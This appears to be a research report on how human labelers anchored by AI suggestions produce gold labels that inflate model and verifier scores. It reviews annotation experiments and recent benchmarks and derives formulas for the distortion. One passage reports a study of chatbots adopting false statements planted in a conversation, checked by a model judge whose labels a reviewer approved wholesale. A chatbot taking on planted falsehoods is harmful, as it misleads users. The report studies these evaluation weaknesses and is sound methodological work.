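Marcus and colleagues compared correcting a tagger's output with labeling from scratch. Marcus's team concluded that correction was much faster and gave more consistent and more accurate labels, according to *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Annotators agreed on 96.5% of the labels when they corrected the tagger's output and on 92.8% when they worked from scratch.

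Later projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages also started with labels from automatic tools. Researchers treated the corrected labels as gold and used them to train and test new programs.

### Two parsers and three gold standards

Berzak and colleagues tested how a program's score changes when people make the gold labels by correcting its output. They used two parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. In "she reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The labeled attachment score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right relation.

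The annotators were five MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a minor in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then each labeled about 800 sentences from English learners' essays over five months. The experiment used 360 sentences from the same source.

For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of the students to different jobs. One labeled the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed those labels. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program, and they had to mark every word as approved or corrected. This gave the researchers three gold standards for the same sentences.

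| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers were practically tied on the human-made labels, but each led on labels edited from its own output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5. An evaluator using either edited set would have concluded that the parser that produced the pre-annotation was better. Turbo's measured error rate also fell by more than a third, from about 18% to 11%.

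Each parser also scored higher against labels edited from the other parser's output than against human-made labels, by 2.8 points for RBG and 2.1 for Turbo. The parsers were trained on the same treebank and gave the same answer for about 87% of words, so they shared many mistakes. When a reviewer approved one of Turbo's mistakes, RBG often got credit for the same mistake.

On average, a parser gained 6.3 points on labels edited from its own output and 2.5 points on labels edited from the other parser's output. Using one model to suggest labels and testing a different one would therefore have removed only about 60% of the increase.

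The human-made labels were also subject to anchoring, since a reviewer saw the first student's work and changed only about 5% of it. But that student had not seen either parser's output, so there was no reason for the remaining mistakes to favor one parser over the other.

### Whether the edited labels were worse

A higher score isn't always inflated, since a parser might avoid a mistake that a tired student made, and a reviewer would then be right to keep the parser's answer. To check, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, rank the competing labels wherever the gold standards differed. The student did not know where each label came from.

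The human-made and Turbo-based standards differed on the partner word in 444 places. Judges preferred the human-made label in about 284 of these (64%) and did not in the other 160 or so. Results for parts of speech and relations were similar, and the preference was somewhat weaker against the RBG-based labels. The edited labels were therefore worse overall, but some of the increase in the parsers' scores was justified.

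When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, judges preferred the human-made label in 74% to 85% of cases, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the approved label. Most of the advantage that a parser had on labels edited from its own output was therefore undeserved. The increase common to both parsers is harder to assess, because their shared answers were nearly as good as the students'. However, the judges belonged to the same small group as the annotators and may have shared their habits.

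This result contradicts the 1993 Penn Treebank finding that correcting a program's output gives better labels. One likely reason is that Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the labels made from scratch, which removed many careless mistakes. Their annotators were also more experienced than those in the Penn Treebank comparison, which took place at the start of that project. Pre-annotation may improve the work of one inexperienced annotator but worsen labels that experienced people would otherwise make and review themselves.

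### Clinicians who overlooked what the software missed

Some annotators have to both find the items that need a label and choose the label. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of work in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 participants, whom they call clinicians, were four medical school graduates and 14 medical students in their third or fourth year.

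The clinicians marked every phrase in a set of hospital notes that named a clinical concept, then matched each phrase to one of more than 400,000 entries in a medical vocabulary. This takes medical knowledge. For example, "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, mental status or medical student. In the first stage, the clinicians found all the phrases themselves. In the second, most of them received notes in which the software had already marked some phrases and matched them to entries. They could accept each suggestion with one click, change it or delete it.

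The researchers controlled how many of these suggestions were wrong. When the software had marked a real concept but chosen the wrong entry, the median clinician accepted the mistake 17% of the time. Some of the wrong entries matched the phrase only in wording. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, though they could have seen the definition by pressing a button. Flags that marked some suggestions as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

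Five clinicians also saw suggestions on phrases that should not have been marked, and they kept an average of 33% of these suggestions. One such phrase, "conditions. Exam", ran from the end of one sentence into the next, and two of the five kept it. No clinician in the other groups marked that phrase or Levy and colleagues' other examples, so the suggestions almost certainly caused these errors. The 33% is less certain because the paper gives the number of wrongly marked phrases as 21 in one place and 32 in another.

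Suggestions also affected the phrases that the software had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions labeled a median of 58% of these, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the comparison between groups is weak by itself. But Levy and colleagues also compared each clinician's results with that clinician's first-stage results on similar phrases. The share labeled rose by an average of 4% among those who still had no suggestions and fell by 12% among those who now had them.

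The clinicians did not notice the change. All those who received suggestions said the marked phrases made it easier to label the rest. One reported double-checking for unannotated parts, although this person's share of such phrases had dropped from 63% to 37%. Labelers' own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether suggestions influenced them.

These omissions resemble the cancers that readers overlooked when the AI gave no warning. In a dataset, they also raise the software's measured recall, the share of real concepts it finds. A concept that neither the software nor the clinician marked is missing from the gold set, so it isn't counted as one the software missed.

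Suppose software marks 76 of the 100 concepts in a note, so its true recall is 76%. At the rates in this experiment, unassisted clinicians would mark about 68 of those 76 concepts and 18 of the other 24. Measured against their gold set of 86 concepts, the software's recall would be 79%. Assisted clinicians would mark about 75 of the 76 but only 14 of the other 24, and the software's measured recall would be 84%. The assisted set contains more of the real concepts, but it overstates the software's recall by eight points instead of three.

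Skill did not protect the clinicians from accepting wrong entries. The clinician who accepted the most, 58%, had been more accurate than average in the first stage, and the one who accepted the fewest, 8%, had been less complete than average. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from skill, but an evaluator can't assume that the most accurate labelers will be the hardest to influence.

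### Topic labels from policy and education analysts

Language models can suggest labels for material that earlier programs couldn't handle, such as long interviews. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts in international policy to label interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of two transcripts. They saw the topics GPT-4 had chosen for one transcript and worked alone on the other. Each of the four transcripts was labeled by one expert with GPT-4's suggestions and by a different expert without them.

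GPT-4's labels matched those of assisted experts much better than those of unassisted experts. Its precision, the share of its labels that the expert also gave, was 44.0% against unassisted labels and 71.4% against assisted ones. Its recall, the share of the expert's labels that it also gave, rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) rose from 0.44 to 0.72.

The experts worked at 96 words per minute without suggestions and 225 with them, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The faster pace is close to ordinary reading speed, which leaves little time to consider 20 possible topics for each paragraph. The experts were also thinking aloud as they worked.

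Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a hundred trillion for the change in agreement. Their test treated the paragraphs as independent observations, but all of them came from four people and four transcripts, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Still, agreement with GPT-4 was higher with suggestions on every transcript, by between 9 and 48 points. The experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so it can't show how many of the additional matches were mistakes.

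GPT-4 also influenced which topics the experts thought of. Before the labeling task, two of them drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's 22 suggestions, and the other two drew one up without help. The assisted pair settled on 12 topics, mostly by grouping or removing GPT-4's, while the unassisted pair settled on 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those did not appear in any form on GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. Gold labels can't include a category that is missing from the guidelines, however carefully people label.

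Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, but added a condition with a warning. Six analysts labeled school improvement plans written by principals in Missouri. Each analyst labeled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a warning to be skeptical of them because of anchoring.

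The analysts agreed with the model on 54.6% of labels when they worked alone, 73.4% when they saw its suggestions and 71.4% when they were also warned about anchoring. The suggestions raised agreement by about 19 points, and the warning removed about two of those. Everyone did the warned condition last, so an order effect could have hidden some of the warning's benefit. Still, these results give no reason to expect that telling labelers about anchoring will prevent it.

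In the same paper, however, Akter and colleagues compared how often each of 13 topics appeared in the different conditions and found no statistically significant differences. They conclude that analysts did not rely too heavily on the suggestions.

But this analysis can't establish whether the model's labels influenced the analysts, because analysts can use a topic equally often while assigning it to different paragraphs. Suppose an analyst working alone gives the topic "attendance" to paragraphs 1 and 2, but gives it to paragraphs 2 and 3 after seeing the model's labels. The total is still two, but the labels for paragraphs 1 and 3 have changed. A benchmark scores each item separately, so agreement on individual paragraphs is the more relevant measure. The sample was also small, so the analysis could have missed changes of several percentage points in a topic's frequency.

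### The largest rise in scores, among crowdworkers

Schroeder and colleagues had far more participants (410), but these were crowdworkers, not experts. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" (a reason for a decision).

GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a line of text. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions. On the label "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. An evaluator would conclude from the assisted labels, but not from the unassisted ones, that GPT-4 could recognize this theme fairly well.

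The suggestions also changed what researchers would conclude about the community from the dataset. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data. Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which made a rare motive look fairly common.

When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, it reached 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unassisted people. Labels influenced by GPT-4 would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, just as labels edited from one parser's output raised the other parser's score. The researchers did not report that comparison.

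Unlike in the experiment with policy experts, the suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without GPT-4's suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the unassisted group, so they had not stopped reading.

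Because the task was subjective, some of these changes may not be errors. An annotator may correctly decide that a suggested label fits. But to test whether GPT-4 interprets conversations as people do, an evaluator needs labels from people who haven't seen GPT-4's suggestions.

### How much disagreement suggestions remove

The four experiments with comparable figures used different measures, but each shows how much of the disagreement between people and the model disappeared once people saw the model's output.

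| Experiment | Labelers | Measure | Unassisted | Assisted | Mismatch removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues | Trained students | Turbo's attachment score | 82.3% | 89.2% | 39% |
| Choi and colleagues | Policy experts | Kappa with GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Akter and colleagues | Education analysts | Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 41% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Crowdworkers | GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 | 60% |

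If labelers adopted the model's label on 40% of items and judged the rest as they would have alone, about 40% of the mismatch would disappear. The last column is therefore a rough estimate of the adoption rate, the share of items on which labelers adopt the model's label without judging the item themselves. The estimate is probably too high, because some labelers will have considered a suggestion properly and agreed with it.

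The crowdworkers' figure is the highest, which fits the idea that training and expertise offer some protection. But the tasks differ as much as the annotators do. Grammar has detailed rules, so a trained student can often see that a parser is wrong, while a suggested theme for a conversation is easier to accept. Even the lowest figure, 39%, came from annotators with months of practice on the same kind of sentences.

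### Rising agreement as a symptom

Labelers tend to agree more when they see the same suggestions, as in the throat biopsy study. The average kappa between pairs of education analysts rose from 0.57 to 0.71. When the five annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment worked without help, only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by all five. When those tags were already highlighted on the screen, the share rose to 38%.

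Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, using social media comments about the housing market. Annotators first labeled comments by themselves, then corrected labels from a language model in a second round. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels and the combinations in which they appeared had changed.

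Different comments in the second round could have produced such a change, but this is unlikely because the model's own labels did not shift similarly. Practice is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the assisted round came second and annotators often agree more as they gain experience.

Five matching labels from people who saw the same suggestion may contain little more information than the model's label alone. But if agreement between labelers doesn't rise when they see suggestions, that isn't proof that they labeled independently. Suppose two labelers working alone agree with each other on 70% of items, and each agrees with the model on 60%. If each then copies the model's label on a separate random 40% of items, their agreement with the model rises to 76%, but their agreement with each other stays at 70% because on many items only one of them copies. If they copy on the same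 40% of items, perhaps the hardest ones, their agreement with each other rises to 82%. Berzak and colleagues warn that anchoring can create false disagreement as well as false agreement.

To measure human agreement without this problem, they had pairs of students independently label 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Separate reviewers then corrected each version. The two versions agreed on 95.65% of part-of-speech labels, which is lower than the agreement between automatic taggers and the treebank's gold labels, which had been above 97% for over a decade.

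Taggers trained on the treebank may score high partly because they learn its conventions, including arbitrary ones. But the treebank's annotators made its labels by correcting a tagger's output, so the high scores may also partly reflect tagger mistakes that the annotators left in place. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Why some studies find little bias

Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, studied annotators who marked the steps of diagnostic reasoning in written texts. They reported that suggestions made annotation faster and better without introducing notable bias. Levy and colleagues describe the conclusions of earlier pre-annotation research as mixed.

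Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from what researchers measured. According to Levy and colleagues, the earlier studies generally had two to four annotators and measured overall agreement with a gold standard or with other annotators. They did not directly examine how annotators handled wrong suggestions, so they could have missed mistakes copied from the suggestions.

The first stage of Levy and colleagues' experiment shows how easily researchers could miss the effect. When a clinician highlighted a phrase, the software normally listed up to ten possible entries for it. One group saw this list, another saw no list, and a third saw the list with the right entry removed for a quarter of the less obvious phrases.

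Clinicians with the normal list found and correctly labeled 80% of the concepts, compared with 76% for those without a list. For some phrases, the software's normal list never included the right entry. On these, clinicians with a list kept searching more than 80% of the time and did about as well as those without one. From these results alone, a researcher would have concluded that the suggestions did no harm.

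The harm appeared only on phrases for which the researchers had removed from the list an entry that the software would normally have found. Clinicians with the altered list labeled 53% of these phrases correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have led them to "echocardiogram". The clinicians had apparently learned where the software tended to fail and were less alert where they expected it to succeed. Evaluators most need gold labels to reveal these unexpected failures.

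The form of the suggestions also matters. With a list of ten entries, the clinician must first find the phrase and then choose, whereas a filled-in label requires only a click. Levy and colleagues conclude that lists are unlikely to cause significant bias but that filled-in labels need caution. Their result with the altered lists suggests that even lists are safe only when their errors are the kind the labeler expects.

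The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter had annotators check values in tables of emissions data and told them the values came from an AI. Some annotators only had to flag a wrong value, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply it left more errors in place, but they also marked fewer correct values as wrong.

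The task was objective and the answers could be checked against the tables, so differences in interpretation can't easily explain the missed errors. The researchers suggest that annotators had a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. An interface that lets an expert accept a label with one click but requires typing to correct it creates the same incentive.

The researchers varied the AI's accuracy on the first three screens, but this did not change how annotators treated the next seven. Three screens may be too few to build or destroy trust, but the result suggests that annotators won't necessarily become careful after seeing a few early mistakes.

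Attitudes toward AI did seem to matter. Beck (2025) reports in his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that annotators who were more skeptical of AI judged the suggested values more accurately. They changed too many correct values, but they missed fewer errors, and the second effect was larger. More than half of the annotators did not answer the attitude survey, and skeptics may be more careful for other reasons. The finding therefore doesn't show that making annotators more skeptical would improve their labels. The warning to the education analysts had very little effect.

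## What published benchmarks reveal about their labelers' exposure to AI

The annotation experiments measured how far suggestions move labels, but they can't show whether the people who labeled a particular benchmark saw suggestions. Researchers' descriptions of their labeling sometimes include this information. In four papers from 2025 and 2026, labelers or reviewers started from model output instead of the raw material.

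### Reviewing a model's labels

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) trained four small language models to recognize emotion and tone in Polish texts. The training labels came from a large model, DeepSeek-V3, which answered 24 yes-or-no questions about each of 10,000 texts, such as whether the text was funny or offensive. It labeled every text three times, and the majority answer became the label.

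To check a sample, two annotators first reviewed 40 text fragments with the model's labels visible and corrected any they disagreed with. Their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. The researchers then had them work without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 fragments.

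This is weak evidence that the model's labels hardly influenced the annotators. Langner and colleagues don't say how large the "slight decrease" was, or whether agreement fell with the model, between the annotators or both. The blind phase also came second, after each annotator had seen 960 of DeepSeek-V3's labels, and the researchers had provided no definitions or guidelines. The annotators may have learned from the model what counts as "inspiring" or "ironic", in which case their blind labels weren't fully independent.

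However, the annotators did not simply accept the model's answers. Langner and colleagues report how often two labelers' "yes" answers coincided, on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotators scored 0.818 and 0.803 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.791 with each other. If all three gave about the same number of "yes" answers, then when one annotator disagreed with the model, the other did too nearly half the time. That is far more often than chance would produce, so both were probably reading the texts. The figures can't show how many of the model's mistakes both left in place.

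People checked DeepSeek-V3's labels on only 200 of the 10,000 texts, so the small models' test scores mainly measure agreement with DeepSeek-V3. The check served to justify relying on those labels, so if the reviewers let mistakes through, readers will have too much confidence in the whole dataset.

In another case, researchers used the gold labels to test a verifier. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots accept false statements placed in a conversation, such as "Kyoto is the capital of Japan." A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether each of 22,500 replies adopted the false statement and rated the severity from 1 to 5.

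To check the judge, the researchers had an automated labeler score 120 replies and gave the scores to an outside annotator for review. They call this labeler "the AI judge" in their appendix, so it was apparently the judge that the gold labels were supposed to test. The annotator had instructions to score each reply independently, but changed none of the 120 yes-or-no labels. The researchers therefore reported perfect agreement between the judge and the human.

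Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator may have deferred to the labeler, although the replies may also have been easy to classify. The annotator was paying some attention, since they changed 15 of the 19 severity scores of 4 that the labeler had given, and one of the other 101 scores.

If the annotator judged independently, finding no disagreement in 120 replies means the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 2.5%, but the result sets no such limit if the annotator tended to approve whatever was on the screen. A few wrong labels would not change the ranking of the three chatbots, which adopted the false statement in 0%, 23.2% and 37.9% of replies after it appeared. But the perfect agreement can't show that the judge is accurate enough to compare models whose rates are closer together.

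The annotator also knew which chatbot had written each reply. Five of the six corrections to Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite's scores made them more severe, while the only correction to a GPT-5.4 Mini score made it less severe. Giovanny and colleagues suggest that the models' reputations may have influenced the corrections. Seven corrections are too few to show this, but the concern is reasonable, since a model's name can sway a labeler as well as its output can.

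### Building reference answers from model output

Some benchmarks need written reference answers rather than categories. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepER-Med*, created such a benchmark with 100 medical research questions, such as what the earliest imaging signs of a particular eye disease are. Eleven biomedical experts wrote the questions, then rated four answers to each of their own, from the researchers' system DeepER-Med, OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google AI Mode. The researchers hid the systems' names and put all the answers in a common format based on DeepER-Med's.

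The expert then chose one or more of the four answers as candidates for the reference. The researchers replaced candidates that had untraceable citations. When no single answer was good enough, another model, GPT-5.2-pro, combined several. Experts and GPT-5.2-pro reviewed the result, and revisions continued until both approved it. The procedure has no step in which an expert writes an answer before seeing the systems' answers.

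The experts rated the systems directly, so the paper's main comparison does not depend on these references. They judged DeepER-Med's answers highly accurate on 77 questions and its best competitor's on 69. They could still have given a persuasive mistake a good rating. The experts were also coauthors of the paper, so some may have recognized their own system's style even though the systems' names were hidden.

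The references matter more if later researchers use them to score other systems. Experts chose DeepER-Med's answer as the best or joint best on 60 questions, compared with 43 for the next system. Many references therefore probably began as DeepER-Med's text, which would give DeepER-Med an advantage in any test that rewards similarity to the references. A finding that all four systems overlooked would also be missing from the reference unless an expert added it.

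Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, used models for even more of the labeling. They work for Banting Health AI and tested the company's system for extracting information from clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. One person extracted the information from 23 protocols, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 each produced another version. GPT-5 then read each protocol with its three versions, which were in random order and didn't show their sources, and either chose one or wrote a new one.

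Human experts reviewed 64 of GPT-5's decisions. They confirmed 35 of the 40 in which it had the least confidence and all 24 in a random sample. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from this that their labels are about as accurate as those from two people working blind. But even if the reviewers were fully independent, 24 confirmations out of 24 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. The reviewers were also judging decisions GPT-5 had already made, and no one produced the double-blind labels that would test the claim.

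The same experiment shows how such a reference can affect people's scores. Thirteen trial coordinators extracted information from one protocol by themselves and from another by correcting the company system's output. On adverse events, they scored 76.3 out of 100 with AI and 45.5 without it. Some of the improvement was real, because coordinators working alone often left difficult fields blank. But Babaeipour and colleagues note that their reference was usually more detailed than human annotation, so a coordinator who wrote a correct but shorter entry could score lower than one who kept the AI's longer version.

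### Overlap between labeling models and tested models

| Study | What people reviewed | Models that produced it | What the labels tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langner and colleagues | Proposed labels | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3's reliability as a labeler |
| Giovanny and colleagues | Proposed scores | Apparently DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge |
| Wang and colleagues | Four written answers, some later combined | The four competing systems and GPT-5.2-pro | No system yet; direct ratings produced the published scores |
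| Babaeipour and colleagues | A version chosen or written by GPT-5 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 and GPT-5 | GPT-4o and a system using newer Claude models |

The first two studies each tested a model on labels that the same model had proposed, the arrangement that inflated scores most in the parser experiment. In the protocol study, GPT-4o supplied candidate labels, served as a baseline and judged how well each system's output matched the reference. It scored only 62.6%, against 87.8% for the company's system, so any bias in its favor did not put it ahead. The company's system used newer versions of Claude, which may share tendencies with the Claude 3 that supplied other candidates, so the net effect on the gap between the two scores is unclear.

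### Why researchers choose assisted labeling

Researchers have good reasons for working this way. Langner and colleagues would have needed about 50% more time to label all their fragments blind. Wang and colleagues cite the high cost of expert curation. Blind labeling is especially laborious for their questions because an expert who answers an open research question from scratch has to search the literature and write a short review.

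Babaeipour and colleagues argue that people working alone can't produce a complete reference. Protocols may run to more than 100 pages, with related details scattered across sections, and the researchers needed hundreds of items from them. Their coordinators also made simple copying errors without AI. One wrote the drug name "TPI 28" instead of "TPI 287", and another dropped a digit from a trial's registration number.

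A model that helps people find more items can also make a benchmark stricter. But items the model misses may still be absent from the reference, as in Levy and colleagues' experiment with hospital notes.

### Physicians who wrote answers with and without model help

HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to comparing experts who saw AI answers with experts who didn't. OpenAI asked physicians to write ideal answers to some of the conversations. Some physicians worked without model answers, while others could see and improve on answers from OpenAI's models. An automated grader scored the physicians' answers against criteria that physicians had written.

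Physicians who saw answers from 2024 models scored higher than both the models themselves and physicians who saw no answers, so they were evidently doing more than copying. However, physicians who saw answers from April 2025 models did not improve on those answers.

Anchoring could explain this second result, since a physician who is shown a polished answer may leave its flaws uncorrected. But the newer answers may have left physicians few improvements to make, or few that the criteria would reward. The total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

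Suppose a model's answer meets 30 of 40 criteria. Physicians who edit it fix two of the ten failures but lose two criteria elsewhere, so they also score 30. Physicians working alone meet only 20 criteria, but these include five of the ten that the model failed. Seeing the model's answer therefore raises the physicians' score by ten but makes them miss three criteria they would have met alone. Researchers would have to compare the two groups on the criteria the model failed to detect this loss.

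HealthBench scores models against the criteria, so the physicians' answers were not gold labels. Any anchoring in those answers would have affected the comparison between models and physicians, but not the models' scores.

### Experts who saw no model output

Blind labeling is possible even with long and complicated records. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients at the hospital typically had 55 documents each. Two oncologists answered every question from the records before the researchers evaluated any system. Neither saw the other's answer or any model output, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements.

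The two oncologists agreed on 65.2% of the questions. The haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%, leaving 469 questions. The oncologists' disagreements show which questions are hard or ambiguous.

The haematologist later reviewed 115 answers in which the best system differed from the blind labels, and judged that the system was right and the label wrong in 11 cases. In another 39, both answers were defensible. The haematologist was not formally blind to the system's performance, so the system's answers could have swayed these judgments too. But the original labels already existed, which limits the effect of any such influence. Accepting all 11 corrections would raise the system's agreement with the labels in that test run from 77.8% to about 80% at most.

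Machine-made reference answers can contain far more mistakes than reviewers correct. For *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) wrote 400 questions about hospital records that depend on details software often loses, such as whether a disease belongs to the patient or a relative. Software generated the reference answers, and physicians made 54 corrections. Stinard, an emergency physician, also audited 120 questions and found 56% of the references defective. At that rate, about 224 of the 400 generated references would be defective, far more than 54 corrections could repair.

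Eight references attributed a relative's disease to the patient, one of the mistakes the benchmark was designed to catch. A system that made the same mistake would have received credit.

The choice of reference may also have affected the main result. Stinard built a system that retrieves facts from a patient's records for a language model. When a keyword program scored 362 answers against the generated references, the system beat the same model without the records by 39.5 percentage points. When two outside physicians judged the answers, the system's advantage was 22.0 points on the 50 questions where they agreed (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5). The questions and scoring methods also differed, so defective references may explain only part of the difference between the two results.

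The ClinicalBench audit provides evidence about the quality of generated references, but it can't show whether anchoring led anyone to approve a mistake, because no group of physicians wrote references without seeing the software's answers. Stinard also saw the references while rating them and had built both the benchmark and the system. Partly for this reason, Stinard made the outside physicians' ratings the main result.

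### Exposure without a measured effect

Most of these papers show that labelers saw model output, but without a comparison group that didn't see it, they can't show how it affected the labels. The controlled experiments can't show this either, because their estimates may not hold for a benchmark with different labelers, material and model suggestions.

It can be hard to discover even whether labelers were exposed to AI. Giovanny and colleagues call their gold set a "human-annotated sample" in the abstract and describe an independent audit by a human expert in the main text. Only the appendix explains that an automated labeler scored every reply first. Babaeipour and colleagues refer to "expert-supported reference annotations" in their abstract, which gives little idea that GPT-5 made the decisions and experts reviewed 64 of them.

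Many papers have no appendix documenting whether labelers saw AI outputs. "Verified by experts" could mean that experts worked out each answer themselves or that they approved a model's answer with one click. Even a blind protocol may apply only to the output that researchers supply, and a labeler working on her own computer can still consult a chatbot. Researchers who document exposure may also be more careful than those who don't, so we can't infer from their papers how common exposure is or how well labelers elsewhere resist it.

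## How influenced labels distort model scores and verifier calibration

Published papers rarely show how often labelers copied a model's answers, but we can calculate how a given amount of copying would change a score. In this calculation, a model gets a share *p* of a set of yes-or-no questions right. An expert working alone would get a share *q* right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. She uses the model's answer as her label on a share *a* of the questions (the adoption rate). We first assume that *a* is the same whether the model is right or wrong.

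### The score of a single model

When the expert adopts the model's answer, the model gets credit even for a mistake. When she judges for herself, the model gets credit if both are right or both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The model's measured accuracy is therefore

*a* + (1 − *a*)[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

and the share of correct labels is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

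The table gives the results for a model that is right 80% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Adoption rate | Model's measured accuracy | Correct labels | Model's mistakes marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| 23% | 80% | 88% | 31% |
| 50% | 87% | 85% | 55% |
| 80% | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Blind labels make this model look worse than it is. Out of 100 answers, the expert wrongly rejects eight of the 80 right ones and wrongly accepts two of the 20 wrong ones, so the model scores 74% instead of 80%. At an adoption rate of 50%, the score rises to 87%, which is seven points too high, even though the labels have become less accurate.

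At about 23%, the two distortions cancel. The labels mark about six right answers as wrong and about six wrong answers as right, so the model's score is exactly right even though nearly a third of its mistakes count as correct. A plausible score is therefore not evidence that the labels are sound.

Subtracting 0.10 and dividing by 0.80 corrects for the expert's known error rate and turns the 74% score on blind labels into the true 80%. But if the expert adopted half of the model's answers, the same correction turns 87% into 96%, which is further from 80% than the uncorrected score.

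If the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 85%, an adoption rate of 50% raises the share of correct labels from 85% to 90%. The model's score rises from 81.5% to about 91%, closer to its true accuracy of 95%. Someone who wants labels for training another model might welcome this. But 57.5% of the model's mistakes are now labeled correct, up from 15%, and the score still approaches 100% as adoption rises.

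Copying also makes a model's progress harder to measure. If experts are right 90% of the time, a model whose accuracy improves from 80% to 90% gains eight points on blind labels. It gains only four if experts adopt half of each version's answers when labeling its test. The annotation experiments suggested adoption rates of roughly 40% to 60%, though these figures are probably too high.

The average adoption rate isn't enough to predict how distorted the labels and scores will be, because experts may adopt right and wrong answers at different rates. Suppose the expert in the table still adopts 50% of the model's answers overall. If she adopts 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, 93% of her labels are correct and the model scores 81%, close to its true 80%. If she adopts 45% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, perhaps because she needs help with the same questions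 the model often gets wrong, only 81% of her labels are correct and the model scores 90%.

### Independent and shared label errors

A more general rule covers all of these cases. A label error on a right answer costs the model a point it deserved, and a label error on a wrong answer gives it a point it did not deserve. On yes-or-no questions,

measured accuracy − true accuracy = 2*s* − *e*

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong and *s* is the share of questions on which the label and the model are both wrong. The score is too high whenever more than half of the label errors fall on the model's own mistakes. At an adoption rate of 50%, the expert in the table makes 15 label errors per 100 questions, and 11 of them are on questions the model got wrong. The score is therefore too high by 22 minus 15, or seven points.

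The rule applies whatever caused the errors, so blind labels can inflate a score too. The expert who is right 90% of the time mislabels ten of every 100 questions. If the model gives the same wrong answers to all ten, it scores 90% on blind labels instead of its true 80%.

When there are more than two possible answers, experts who work alone may make different mistakes from the model. For example, a pathologist and a model can misclassify the same tumor in different ways, in which case the model gets no credit. A mistake copied from the model always matches its output, so seeing the output distorts the model's score relatively more when there are many possible answers.

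### Rankings of models

Influenced labels can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, if model A is right 80% of the time, model B 85% and the expert 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, A scores 74% and B scores 78% on blind labels. If the expert sees A's answers and adopts half of them, A scores 87% and B 74.5%. An adoption rate of just over 12% is enough to reverse the order.

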